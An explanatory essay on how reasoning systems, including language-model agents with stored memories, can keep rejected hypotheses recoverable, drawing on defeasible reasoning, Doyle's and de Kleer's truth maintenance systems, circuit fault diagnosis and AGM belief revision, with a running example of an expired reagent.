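# Keeping rejected hypotheses recoverable in AI reasoning

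## What it takes to keep a rejected hypothesis recoverable

A reasoning system is anything that draws conclusions from evidence and stores some of them for later use, such as a person, a research field, a database program, or an AI agent built on a language model. When a system stops relying on a hypothesis, it can delete the hypothesis, leave it in a log, mark it as false, or store it with the grounds for rejecting it. The choice matters when those grounds later turn out to be faulty. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, when they built programs that stored a justification for each belief, listing the other beliefs it depended on. The problem has become pressing again because language-model agents work across many sessions and read their own earlier conclusions from stored notes.

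A rejected hypothesis is one that the system is not currently using as a premise. Retaining it means keeping it somewhere in the store. Recoverability also requires that the system can find the hypothesis and restore it when the reason for rejecting it fails.

### Ways of being rejected

The definition of rejection covers very different cases. A laboratory might reject the hypothesis that a certain compound blocks a certain enzyme because a test contradicts it, which makes it refuted. If a journal instead retracts the only study that suggested it, the hypothesis is unsupported, but there is still no evidence against it. A rival hypothesis may rank higher because it explains the same measurements and a few others. The laboratory may also decide that the hypothesis could well be true but would cost too much to test. With stored facts, a newer value can also replace an older one, as when a user's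 city changes from Boston to Austin. The older entry was true when someone wrote it.

The reason an item was rejected determines what would bring it back. A refuted hypothesis returns if the test was faulty, and an unsupported one returns if new evidence turns up. The old address is restored if the user moves back or the update was a mistake. A lower-ranked hypothesis rises when its rival fails. An untested one can become attractive if someone invents an easier test, even when the evidence hasn't changed. A store that records only the word "rejected" doesn't show which of these events to watch for.

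*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces a registry for AI research agents that keeps part of this information. Each hypothesis carries the probability the agent assigns it, and only evidence that passes a validation check can change that probability. The agent may label a hypothesis refuted once its probability is 0.2 or lower. A hypothesis that the agent cannot test further becomes dormant, with a written reason. In one example log, a piece of evidence lowers a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16, and the agent marks it refuted. Another hypothesis, with a mid-range probability, goes dormant because a refined version has replaced it. Since "dormant" covers both untestable and superseded hypotheses, the written reason has to show which applies.

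Deciding not to test a hypothesis is different from deciding that it is false. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew this distinction in the 1970s, separating the pursuit of a theory from its acceptance. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) takes up and refines the distinction. Pursuing a theory means spending effort on it, while accepting it means treating it as true, which is warranted only if the evidence supports it. The paper quotes Peter Achinstein's account, in which pursuing a hypothesis includes stating it precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, and deriving and testing its consequences, but not believing it or even thinking it probable. For example, physicists still study the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of magnetism, though they know that it misrepresents real magnets.

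Reopening a rejected hypothesis, in the sense of spending effort to examine it again, is an act of pursuit and doesn't require anyone to believe it first. Charles Sanders Peirce, whom Duerr and Fischer also quote, complained that hypotheses come in great numbers while checking each one takes time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer's rule for choosing between two projects is to prefer the one with the better trade-off between the expected gain in knowledge and the resources required.

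### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Most scientific and everyday inference is defeasible, which means that the premises make a conclusion reasonable, but further information can require us to retract it without showing any premise to be false. *Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, uses the standard example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they have to retract that conclusion, though the swans they saw earlier are still white. Information that has this effect is called a defeater.

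Pollock distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If the conclusion is that all swans are white, a black swan is a rebutting defeater, and so is a statement by Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose that Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has said nothing about swans, and Herbert may be right by accident, but his statement no longer supports the claim that not all swans are white.

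Simon's remark also restores the conclusion that all swans are white, and this restoration is the logical core of recoverability. The observed swans supported that conclusion until Herbert spoke. To work out what to believe now, Pollock starts with the argument that nothing attacks, which is Simon's. It stands, so Herbert's is defeated. The argument from the observed swans then has no undefeated defeater, so its conclusion is reinstated. This works only if the reasoner kept the argument from the observed swans after hearing Herbert.

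Philosophers call information like Simon's a defeater-defeater. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was far away and that his twin was in the library. The witness then learns that she is a compulsive liar, and is again justified in believing that Tom did it. Her statement no longer counts against the original belief, but the record that she made it is still accurate, so a program that checked its stored records one at a time for truth would find nothing to correct.

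Some conflicts can't be resolved in favor of either side. If two equally reliable people come in from outside and disagree about whether it is raining, Pollock advises withholding belief. A defeater can also be partial, lowering the support for a belief without removing it.

### The expired reagent

A laboratory assistant program keeps track of hypotheses for a chemistry group. One hypothesis, H, is that compound K blocks enzyme E. The program holds H because K resembles a drug that blocks E. On 3 March an assay, a laboratory test for the effect, comes back negative, and the program drops H. On 20 March a notice arrives that reagent lot 7, which the technician had used in the assay, had expired in February.

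In Pollock's terms, the negative assay was a rebutting defeater for H, and the notice is an undercutting defeater for the inference from the assay to "K does not block E". The notice returns H to where it stood on 2 March, as a reasonable guess that nobody has properly tested, but it is not evidence that K works. If the reagent had lost only part of its strength, the negative result would still count somewhat against H.

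What the program can do on 20 March depends on what it did on 3 March.

If the program deleted H, the notice has nothing to apply to. The program might propose H again by chance, but it would have to rediscover the resemblance that suggested H, and nothing would prompt it to look for that resemblance.

A flat log, which lists events in the order they happened, would contain H, the assay and the notice. But the notice mentions lot 7, and the line that records the rejection mentions compound K, so somebody would have to think of searching for every use of lot 7, and then for every conclusion drawn from those uses.

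In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often simulated agents act on approvals that are no longer valid. The agents publish objects such as software libraries and remember which ones have passed verification. They then receive a notice that, for example, a signing key has been revoked. The notice mentions only the key, not the objects that depend on it. An agent that stored its memories as separate facts published 62% of the objects that depended on something that had failed. When the records retrieved for a request contained nothing about the failed item, it published 645 of the 657 affected objects that it decided on from memory alone. The rate fell to 0.3% when the researchers added a field to each verdict listing the exact versions it rested on, and had the program check those links across the whole store before returning a verdict. These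 agents had to withdraw approvals, whereas the laboratory program has to restore a rejected idea, but both must find the conclusions that depend on the item in the notice when the notice doesn't list them.

A program that flagged H as false still has the hypothesis and can look it up quickly. But the flag doesn't record the assay, so the program still can't connect the notice to H. A chemist who opened the entry could not tell whether the rejection rested on one bad bottle or six independent experiments. The flag also gives the program a new premise, that K does not block E, and the program may have concluded from it that K's whole chemical family is useless. Such conclusions do harm if they remain after the source is corrected. In experiments in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), correcting a source fact but leaving an outdated conclusion in an agent's memory lowered the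 accuracy of later answers from 99.6% to 90.7%.

Finally, the program may have recorded H with the resemblance that supported it, the assay with its lot number, and a link marking the assay as the reason it rejected H. When the notice about lot 7 arrives, the program can find the assay by its lot number and follow the link to H. It then checks whether any other reason for rejecting H still holds. If none does, H becomes an untested candidate again. If a second assay with a fresh reagent had also come out negative, H would stay rejected and nobody would need to spend an afternoon on it.

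Even this store depends on the decision in March to record the lot number. Without it, the assay would still be linked to H, but nothing would link the notice to the assay. Whoever designs the record has to guess which of the things a result depends on might later fail. Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When their simulated users stated the dependencies in different sessions from the verdicts, the linked memory missed some of the dependencies, and its error rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

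### Retained but out of reach

Three of the four versions of the program keep H, whether in the log, under the flag or with its links, but only the version with links can be relied on to bring it back. Psychologists make a similar distinction in human memory. *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (Michaelian, 2010) describes a record as unavailable if it no longer exists, and as inaccessible if it exists but the person cannot retrieve it at the moment. Most human forgetting is of the second kind. People often recognise what they could not recall, and relearn it faster than they learned it the first time.

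Finding the record may still not be enough, because a system may not act on it. AI research agents tested in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) often reported that withdrawn data no longer supported an answer and then gave that answer anyway. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark built on 400 conflicts between old and new information about a user, models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always apply the updated belief. In the laboratory, a program with this fault would print the notice about lot 7 next to H and still leave K out of its plans.

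A system that revises its conclusions needs to settle what to store about a rejected hypothesis and when to reopen it. It could store the hypothesis alone, or also the evidence, the links between the two, and the assumptions behind them. When a ground for rejection fails, the hypothesis becomes eligible for another look, but a rule for reopening it also has to weigh the effort of looking against the chance of finding something. A system that keeps both the hypothesis and the claim that it is false also needs a way to reason safely with that contradiction, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement.

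### The case for deletion

Keeping everything takes up space and slows retrieval. The philosopher Gilbert Harman appealed to limited storage when he argued against cluttering the mind with trivialities. Michaelian thinks the problem is retrieval time rather than storage, at least for people, whose long-term memory has no practical limit. When more records are accessible, they take longer to search and sort, and each retrieved record tends to set off further thoughts. Michaelian discusses a woman known as AJ, who could say in detail what had happened to her on a given date. She spent much of her time recollecting, and the ability gave her no apparent advantage in daily life or in her studies. Language-model agents face a comparable limit, since a model can read only so many stored notes before it answers.

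Old claims can also mislead a model when the correct claim is in the same prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. When the four were the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the obsolete value. Training probably explains some of these errors, because the obsolete values often matched common knowledge and the invented updates contradicted it.

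Reasoning also needs some premises to stay settled. A chemist who re-examined the grounds for every discarded compound each morning would have no time for new experiments. Harman argues, according to Feldman's (1989) review of the book *Change in View*, that people cannot remember their original justifications and should not try, because doing so would fill their minds with information they do not need. They should give up a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* describes a drawback of forgetting justifications. In experiments, people often keep a belief after learning that its original source was unreliable, and the usual explanation is that they no longer remember that the belief came from that source. The program that flagged H as false likewise has no record of why it did so, and could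 keep rejecting H after learning that the grounds were unreliable.

Feldman proposes a middle position. A person who has forgotten why they believe that someone is governor can rely on the fact that their beliefs about prominent politicians are usually right and that nobody has corrected them lately. A laboratory could likewise let old rejections stand because its assays are usually sound. This takes little effort and is often reasonable, but it doesn't help identify which rejections depended on lot 7.

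Michaelian accepts that outdated records cause errors but prefers losing access to a record over deleting it, because an invalid record may become valid again and restoring access is quicker than relearning it. The benefit depends on how often the system rejects things wrongly, which Vinayaka (2026) varied in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*. Three language models answered questions from stored facts, and the program deleted any labelled "outdated". With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points over keeping everything unlabelled, but with the least reliable labels tested, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Wrongly deleting a current fact did more damage than wrongly keeping an old one.

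In the one model tested, keeping every fact and attaching the labels did about as badly as deletion when many of the labels were wrong, because the labels steered the model towards the wrong fact. Vinayaka got the best practical result by first checking on a sample whether deletion helped, then deleting where it did and keeping everything unlabelled where it did not. That policy reached 65.5% accuracy, against 56.9% for never deleting and 64.1% for always deleting.

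## Truth maintenance systems: recording the reasons for each belief

The laboratory program that could bring compound K back had stored each conclusion with links to the records that supported it. Computer scientists call a program that maintains such links a truth maintenance system. Many later designs start from the one Jon Doyle of MIT published in 1979 in *A Truth Maintenance System*. Doyle's system runs alongside a second program, the problem solver, which contains the rules of the subject and draws the inferences. The problem solver passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, which works out which statements the inferences currently support.

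Truth maintenance systems were originally meant to save computation. A program that searches by trial and error makes a choice, follows up its consequences, and undoes the most recent choice when it meets a contradiction. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) illustrates the waste in this method with a puzzle in three variables, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1. For each value, the program must compute the factorial of a number around 100,000. The results for y must differ from those for both x and z. Trying all eight combinations separately takes 24 of these calculations. Undoing the latest choice takes 14, of which eight are still avoidable. When x = 0 clashes with y = 0, for instance, the program next changes z, which played no part in the clash. It also discards the factorial for z and computes it again later.

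If the program records what each result depends on, it can go straight back to x or y. It can also reuse a discarded result as soon as the choice behind it is made again. In 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had introduced dependency-directed backtracking, the method of going back to a responsible choice, for analysing electronic circuits. Doyle turned the record-keeping into a separate, general-purpose component.

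### Labels, justifications and well-founded support

In Doyle's system, each statement has a node, which is labeled IN if it currently has a valid justification and OUT if it doesn't. The usual kind, a support-list justification, consists of an inlist, an outlist and the node it supports. It is valid when every node on the inlist is IN and every node on the outlist is OUT. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and the node it supports is a premise. A justification with something on its outlist expresses a default, which holds until one of the listed exceptions becomes IN.

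In the compound K example, the node "K blocks E" has "K resembles a drug that blocks E" on its inlist and "K does not block E" on its outlist. The node "K does not block E" has "the assay was negative" on its inlist and "reagent lot 7 had expired" on its outlist. On 3 March the assay result comes IN, so "K does not block E" comes IN and "K blocks E" goes OUT. On 20 March the problem solver adds the expiry of lot 7 as a premise. This invalidates the only justification for "K does not block E", which goes OUT, and "K blocks E" comes back IN without anyone searching the files. As with the lot number earlier, this works only if somebody put the expiry on an outlist on 3 March.

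Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives the exact condition that the labels have to meet. Write a justification as (I, O, c), for inlist, outlist and consequent, and let N be the set of nodes that are IN. The justification is valid when I is a subset of N and no member of O is in N. The labelling is legal if it passes two tests:

1. Whenever (I, O, c) is valid, c is in N.
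2. Every node in N comes at the end of a finite chain of nodes, each of which has a valid justification whose inlist nodes all appear earlier in the chain.

Doyle calls this requirement of a chain well-founded support, and it excludes circular arguments. Suppose the laboratory program has recorded "K's chemical family blocks E" as a reason for "K blocks E", and also the reverse. If the resemblance to the known drug turns out to be a mistake, each statement would still have a valid justification as long as the other stayed IN. But neither statement could start a chain, so both must go OUT.

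Doyle described the relabelling procedure informally, and Beck later wrote it out as explicit code in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (2017). When a new justification arrives for a node that is already IN, the program stores it as a spare. If the justification is invalid, the program stores it with a node that makes it invalid. Otherwise the node's label may have to change, so the program collects that node and every node whose current label depends on it, directly or indirectly. It sets all of these to "unknown", fills in the labels that follow from nodes outside the group, then tries out labels for the rest.

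One of Beck's examples, with five statements a to e, contains both a circular justification and a returning default. Statement b holds unless c does, and a follows from b or from d. Statements c and d each follow from the other, and c also holds by default unless e does. At first a, c and d are IN. Adding e as a premise removes c's default justification. This leaves c and d supported only by each other, so both go OUT. With c OUT, b comes IN again, and a is still IN at the end, now supported by b instead of d.

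### A default that goes OUT and returns

Doyle's 1979 paper describes a program that schedules a meeting, with 10 o'clock and room 813 as its first choices. "The meeting is at 10" has an empty inlist and has "the meeting is not at 10" on its outlist. "The meeting is in room 813" has "the meeting is in room 801" on its outlist. The two statements on the outlists have no justification yet, so they are OUT and both defaults are IN.

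The problem solver then finds that room 813 has another booking at 10, and reports a contradiction that follows from "at 10" and "room 813" together. The backtracker, the part of the system that handles contradictions, traces the contradiction back to the two defaults and records that they are incompatible. It has to defeat one of them and picks the room. It defeats a default by justifying something on the default's outlist, so here it justifies "room 801" using "at 10" and the recorded incompatibility. After relabelling, "room 801" is IN, and "room 813" and the contradiction are OUT.

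Room 801 then turns out to be unavailable at any time, and the problem solver reports a contradiction that follows from "room 801". The support for "room 801" leads back to a single default, the 10 o'clock start, so the backtracker justifies "not at 10", and "at 10" goes OUT. "Room 801" loses its support and also goes OUT, which makes the default for room 813 valid again. The meeting will be in room 813 at a time other than 10 o'clock.

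| Statement | At the start | After the clash over room 813 | After the loss of room 801 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is at 10 | IN | IN | OUT |
| The meeting is not at 10 | OUT | OUT | IN |
| The meeting is in room 813 | IN | OUT | IN |
| The meeting is in room 801 | OUT | IN | OUT |

Room 813 came back even though the news about room 801 didn't mention it. The system had kept the justification for room 813 while the node was OUT, and checked it again when room 801 went OUT.

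OUT means that a statement currently has no valid reason, not that it is false. A statement and its negation have separate nodes, and both can be OUT, as "K blocks E" and "K does not block E" would be before anyone noticed the resemblance or ran an assay. "Room 801" is OUT at the start, when nothing has ever supported it, and again at the end, when it has lost its support. At the end, however, its node still has the invalid justification, and the statement could return if that justification became valid again. The version of the laboratory program that flagged K as false had in effect added "K does not block E" as a premise. A premise has empty lists, so no later notice can invalidate it.

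The backtracker defeats only defaults and never removes a premise or a justification. Doyle explains that if a contradiction follows from premises alone, the system leaves the contradiction IN.

### Assumption sets instead of labels

A network of this kind has one set of labels at a time. The puzzle with x, y and z has two solutions, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the program can't keep both IN to compare them. More generally, if A and B conflict, Doyle's system lets the problem solver work on only one of them at a time, although the conflict rules out only the conclusions that need both. Deliberately switching to a rival hypothesis is also awkward. According to de Kleer, the only direct way is to declare a contradiction, and since that declaration can't be withdrawn, the program can't return to its earlier state.

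His alternative, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, stores each statement with the conditions under which it holds. An assumption is a decision to take something for granted, and an environment is a set of assumptions. A statement holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. An environment is inconsistent if a contradiction follows from it, and the minimal inconsistent environments are called nogoods.

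Each node's label is a list of environments instead of IN or OUT. The system keeps this list consistent (no listed environment is inconsistent), sound (the statement follows from every listed environment), complete (every consistent environment in which the statement holds includes at least one listed environment), and minimal (no listed environment contains another).

An example in de Kleer's paper has five assumptions, A to E, and {A, B, E} is a nogood. The statement x + y = 1 holds under {A, B} and under {B, C, D}, and x = 1 holds under {A, C} and under {D, E}. The problem solver infers y = 0 from the two equations. To find the label of y = 0, the system combines each environment of one equation with each environment of the other, giving {A, B, C}, {A, B, D, E}, {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E}. It drops {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood, and {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A,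 B, C} and is therefore redundant. The label of y = 0 is then {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}.

Switching between rival hypotheses now requires no relabelling. To determine whether y = 0 holds given A, B, C and D, the system checks whether that set includes an environment from the label. It includes {A, B, C}, so y = 0 holds. If the problem solver then replaces A with E, the system makes the same check against the new set. Conclusions from both sets remain in the store, so a hypothesis excluded under one set of assumptions can still be available under another.

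A statement that holds in no known consistent environment has an empty label. De Kleer insists that the system must not delete such a node if it has justifications, because a later justification may supply a consistent environment for it. Nogoods are much harder to remove. The system stores only the smallest ones, since any larger set that contains a nogood is also inconsistent. Removing a nogood therefore means restoring the larger ones it had made redundant and potentially correcting every label in the store. De Kleer advises adding an extra assumption to any justification that might fail, to represent the decision to rely on it. The problem solver can then withdraw the justification by giving up that assumption.

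### Finding the broken part of a circuit

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes one application, a program that diagnoses electronic circuits. The example circuit has three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). Inputs A, D and E are 3, and inputs B and C are 2. M1 multiplies A by C to give X, M2 multiplies B by D to give Y, and M3 multiplies C by E to give Z. A1 adds X and Y to give the output F, and A2 adds Y and Z to give the output G. If every component works, X, Y and Z are all 6, and F and G are both 12. A technician measures F = 10 and G = 12.

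The program makes a separate assumption for each component that it is working. The prediction F = 12 depends on the assumptions for A1, M1 and M2, so the reading of 10 shows that at least one of these components is broken. De Kleer and Williams call such a set of assumptions a conflict, and it serves as a nogood.

The reading of G matches the prediction but still produces a conflict. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 also works, Y must be 4, because F is 10. If M3 and A2 work too, Z is 6 and G should be 10. The technician measured 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 can't all be working. M2 isn't part of this conflict because the argument obtains Y from F and doesn't rely on M2.

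A diagnosis is a set of broken components that includes at least one member of every conflict. Before any measurement, all 32 combinations of working and broken parts are possible, including the one in which nothing is broken. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} leaves three smallest diagnoses: A1 alone, M1 alone and M2 alone. A1 and M1 also belong to the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3}, so each is still a diagnosis after G is read. M2 doesn't belong to it, so M2 must now be paired with a component that does. Pairing it with A1 or M1 is unnecessary, since either of those explains all the readings alone. The remaining pairs are M2 with A2 and M2 with M3. In the second pair, M2 would be giving 4 and M3 would be giving 8.

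The program chooses the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty, calculated as the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. It derives these probabilities from each component's probability of failure, assuming that failures are independent. In this circuit the best choice is X, which will be 4 if M1 is the only broken part and 6 if A1 is.

Suppose the technician misread G. The published program makes no provision for this, because it treats measurements as fixed facts that only accumulate. De Kleer and Williams note that a diagnosis, once eliminated, "can never reappear". The extra assumptions that de Kleer recommends for doubtful justifications would solve the problem. Let RF stand for the decision to rely on the reading of F, and RG for the same decision about G. The nogoods become {RF, A1, M1, M2} and {RF, RG, A1, A2, M1, M3}. Giving up RG disables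 the larger nogood, because no environment without RG can contain it.

| Readings relied on | Conflicts | Smallest diagnoses | Combinations still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing broken | 32 |
| F = 10 | {A1, M1, M2} | A1; M1; M2 | 28 |
| F = 10 and G = 12 | {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3} | A1; M1; A2 with M2; M2 with M3 | 27 |
| G = 12 | None | Nothing broken | 32 |

Withdrawing the reading of G brings back exactly one excluded diagnosis, that M2 alone is broken. The pairs that include M2 are still possible, but they now contain more broken parts than are needed to explain the evidence. Withdrawing the reading of F instead brings back all five excluded combinations: M2 alone, A2 alone, M3 alone, A2 with M3, and no fault at all.

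Measuring G revealed the conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3}, but deriving it also required the reading of F. A technician who filed each conflict under the reading that revealed it would keep this one after discarding the reading of F. The records would then still imply that some component is broken, even though the only remaining reading, G, is what a healthy circuit would produce.

### Limits of the bookkeeping

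With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. De Kleer considers the system practical even with about 1,000 assumptions, because each label lists only minimal environments and most contradictions show up in small sets of assumptions. But a modest network can still produce very large labels. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 premises, and each premise holds under either of two assumptions of its own. This network has only 40 assumptions and 41 justifications, but if no assumptions conflict, the conclusion's label contains 2²⁰ environments, more than a million. De Kleer suggested computing a label only when the problem solver asks for it, though he had not tried this, and contradictions would still need complete labels.

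Doyle's system avoids these lists, but finding its labels can also be slow. If no justification has an outlist, Doyle gives a worst-case time that grows with the cube of the number of beliefs. With outlists, it can grow exponentially. Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that deciding whether a network has any legal labelling is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Some networks have no legal labelling. Suppose one justification makes room 813 free unless the meeting is in it, and another puts the meeting in room 813 if the room is free. If "free" is IN, the meeting goes into the room and "free" loses its support. If "free" is OUT, the meeting isn't there, so "free" has a valid reason. Computer scientists call this an odd loop because it passes through an odd number of outlists. Beck shows that Doyle's procedure never stops on such a network. It can also run forever on his five-statement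 example, which does have a legal labelling, if it keeps trying the labels in an unlucky order. Shuffling the order prevents this in the five-statement case but doesn't help with the odd loop.

The system also records only the links that the problem solver reports. If a chemist concludes from K's failure that its whole family is useless but doesn't enter the inference, the system won't connect the lot 7 notice to that conclusion. The problem solver also has to recognise when two statements mean the same thing. If "K blocks E" and "K inhibits E" get separate nodes, correcting one won't correct the other. The same two requirements apply to language-model agents with provenance graphs, which store where each remembered item came from.

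A restored hypothesis may also come back incomplete, which de Kleer calls the unouting problem. In his example, a program assumes x = 1 and y = 1 and has two large factorials to compute from them. It finishes one, then discovers that a third assumption, that x and y differ, contradicts the first two. When it later returns to x = 1 and y = 1 without the third assumption, the finished factorial is available at once, but the other was never computed. Rerunning all the rules would compute it but would also repeat work already done. In the laboratory, K would return on 20 March with the conclusions that the program had drawn by 3 March, and someone would still have to apply to it whatever the group had learned in between.

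A truth maintenance system records the reasons for beliefs without checking whether anything is true. Doyle came to prefer the name "reason maintenance". The system treats statements as symbols without content, so the problem solver has to report which combinations are contradictory. If someone enters "the assay ran on a Tuesday" as a reason for "K blocks E", the system will label the conclusion IN as readily as it would for a good reason. The problem solver or its user has to judge the reasons, but they can use the record to find a bad one and undo its effects.

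### Are the reasons worth keeping?

Philosophers had a more basic objection, that a rational person doesn't need such records. In a 1992 article, Doyle replied to Gilbert Harman, whose case against remembering justifications was discussed earlier, and to the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Doyle's system belongs to what they call the foundations approach, in which one should hold a belief only if one has a satisfactory reason for it. They favor the coherence approach, in which one may keep a belief as long as it fits with the others, whatever its origin, and should give up as little as possible when something has to change.

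Gärdenfors's main argument, in a passage that Doyle quotes, was that "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He thought the benefits were far smaller. People rarely have to withdraw a justification, he argued, so most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody checked. In his view, losing the original reason for a belief is no ground for dropping it if the belief has caused no trouble.

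Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never compared this burden with that of his own method. That method ranks beliefs by how firmly one holds them, which Gärdenfors calls their epistemic entrenchment, and gives up the least entrenched first. For a finite set of beliefs, the ranking can take exponentially more space than the beliefs themselves. It may also have to change after every new inference. Doyle argues that if the ranking contains all the information that recorded reasons would, keeping it up to date should take about as much work as keeping the reasons. He offers this as a rough argument, since nobody had specified how the rankings should change.

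Gärdenfors thought the reasons could be inferred from the ranking. In his example, someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they give up the belief about rain, the ranking determines whether they also give up the belief about the hat. If they do, the belief about rain was the reason for it. Doyle points out that this test fails when a belief has two independent reasons that are equally entrenched. Giving up either one leaves the belief in place, so neither qualifies as a reason under this test. If two equally trusted assays had each ruled out compound K, the test would identify neither as a reason for rejecting it, and a chemist who learned that one assay was faulty could not look up what grounds remained.

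How often reasons fail depends on the setting. Gärdenfors may be right about most of people's everyday beliefs, but in the software-publishing simulations by Wang and colleagues, where approvals lost their grounds, agents without dependency records still published most of the affected objects. In 1990, Doyle and Michael Wellman explored a compromise in a system that records reasons but uses them to revise beliefs only when that seems convenient. It gives up the guarantee that every belief has well-founded support.

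Doyle tried to show that his system could accommodate Harman's principle that beliefs should persist until there is a reason to give them up. The system would give every belief an additional default justification the first time it came IN, valid unless someone directly challenged that belief. But keeping as many current beliefs as possible also preserves old rejections, which would make rejected hypotheses harder to recover. "K does not block E" would acquire such a justification on 3 March. The notice about lot 7 challenges only the assay, so the conclusion would stay IN and K would stay rejected.

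In the decades after Doyle's reply, most theoretical work followed the coherence approach, using the theory of belief revision that Gärdenfors had developed with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, list criticisms of that theory, including that it has no internal way to mark where a belief came from. They expect the programs of the 1970s and 1980s to contain useful lessons for anyone building such a system today. Belief revision theorists have also worked on the problem, including through an operation called reconsideration, which restores beliefs when the reason for removing them is gone.

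## Belief revision theory: when a removed belief should return

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson gave their theory of belief change its standard form in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), and philosophers usually call it AGM, after their initials. Doyle had built a program, whereas they wrote down conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, whatever mechanism carries it out. One condition, Recovery, guarantees that certain removed beliefs return, and critics soon found cases in which it returns too many. Another, Inclusion, means that giving up one belief can never bring back a different one.

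AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K (unrelated to compound K), which contains every logical consequence of its members. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also counts as believing that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. No one draws every consequence of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which K contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out.

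Three operations change K. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p with all its consequences and removes nothing, even if a contradiction results. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without accepting its negation. Revision, K * p, accepts p and removes whatever conflicts with it. The Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, defines revision in terms of the other two, where ¬p means "not p". For example, someone who learns that a reagent had expired first stops believing that it was still good and then adds the belief that it had expired.

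Contraction has to satisfy six basic postulates:

- **Closure:** K ÷ p contains all its own logical consequences.
- **Success:** K ÷ p does not contain p, unless p is true by logic alone.
- **Inclusion:** K ÷ p ⊆ K, so contraction adds nothing.
- **Vacuity:** if p is not in K, then K ÷ p = K.
- **Extensionality:** if p and q are logically equivalent, then K ÷ p = K ÷ q.
- **Recovery:** K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so removing p and then adding it again restores everything in K.

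There is usually more than one way to give up a belief. In Gärdenfors's example, someone who wants to stop believing that Oscar has his hat on must also give up either the belief that it is raining or the belief that Oscar wears a hat when it rains. AGM takes the maximal subsets of K that do not imply p, selects the best of them, and keeps only the sentences that the selected subsets share. Alchourrón and his co-authors called this partial meet contraction and proved that an operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when it has this form.

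Entrenchment, the ranking that Doyle criticised, is one way to make the selection. A belief q survives the removal of p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p, meaning that the person would sooner give up p than the claim that at least one of the two is true. If p implies q, then q must also be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can consistently give up q and keep p.

### Recovery and Cleopatra's children

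These contractions satisfy Recovery because of how they change the set of possible worlds that K leaves open. Giving up p adds some worlds in which p is false. Adding p again rules out every world in which p is false, which leaves exactly the worlds that K allowed at the start.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised the best-known counterexample to Recovery. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells them that the book is a historical novel, so they give up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later they learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. It seems reasonable for them to believe only that, but under Recovery they must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

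The possible worlds show where the extra beliefs come from. With only s and d to consider, there are four worlds, and the reader starts with only the one in which Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. Contraction adds the only world in which s ∨ d is false, where she had neither. The reader now believes that Cleopatra had either both a son and a daughter or no children at all. No source stated this, but it follows from what the novel said, and contraction left it in place. When the reader then learns that Cleopatra had a child, they conclude that she had both a son and a daughter.

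In another of Hansson's examples, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. New information leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they also have to give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, Recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

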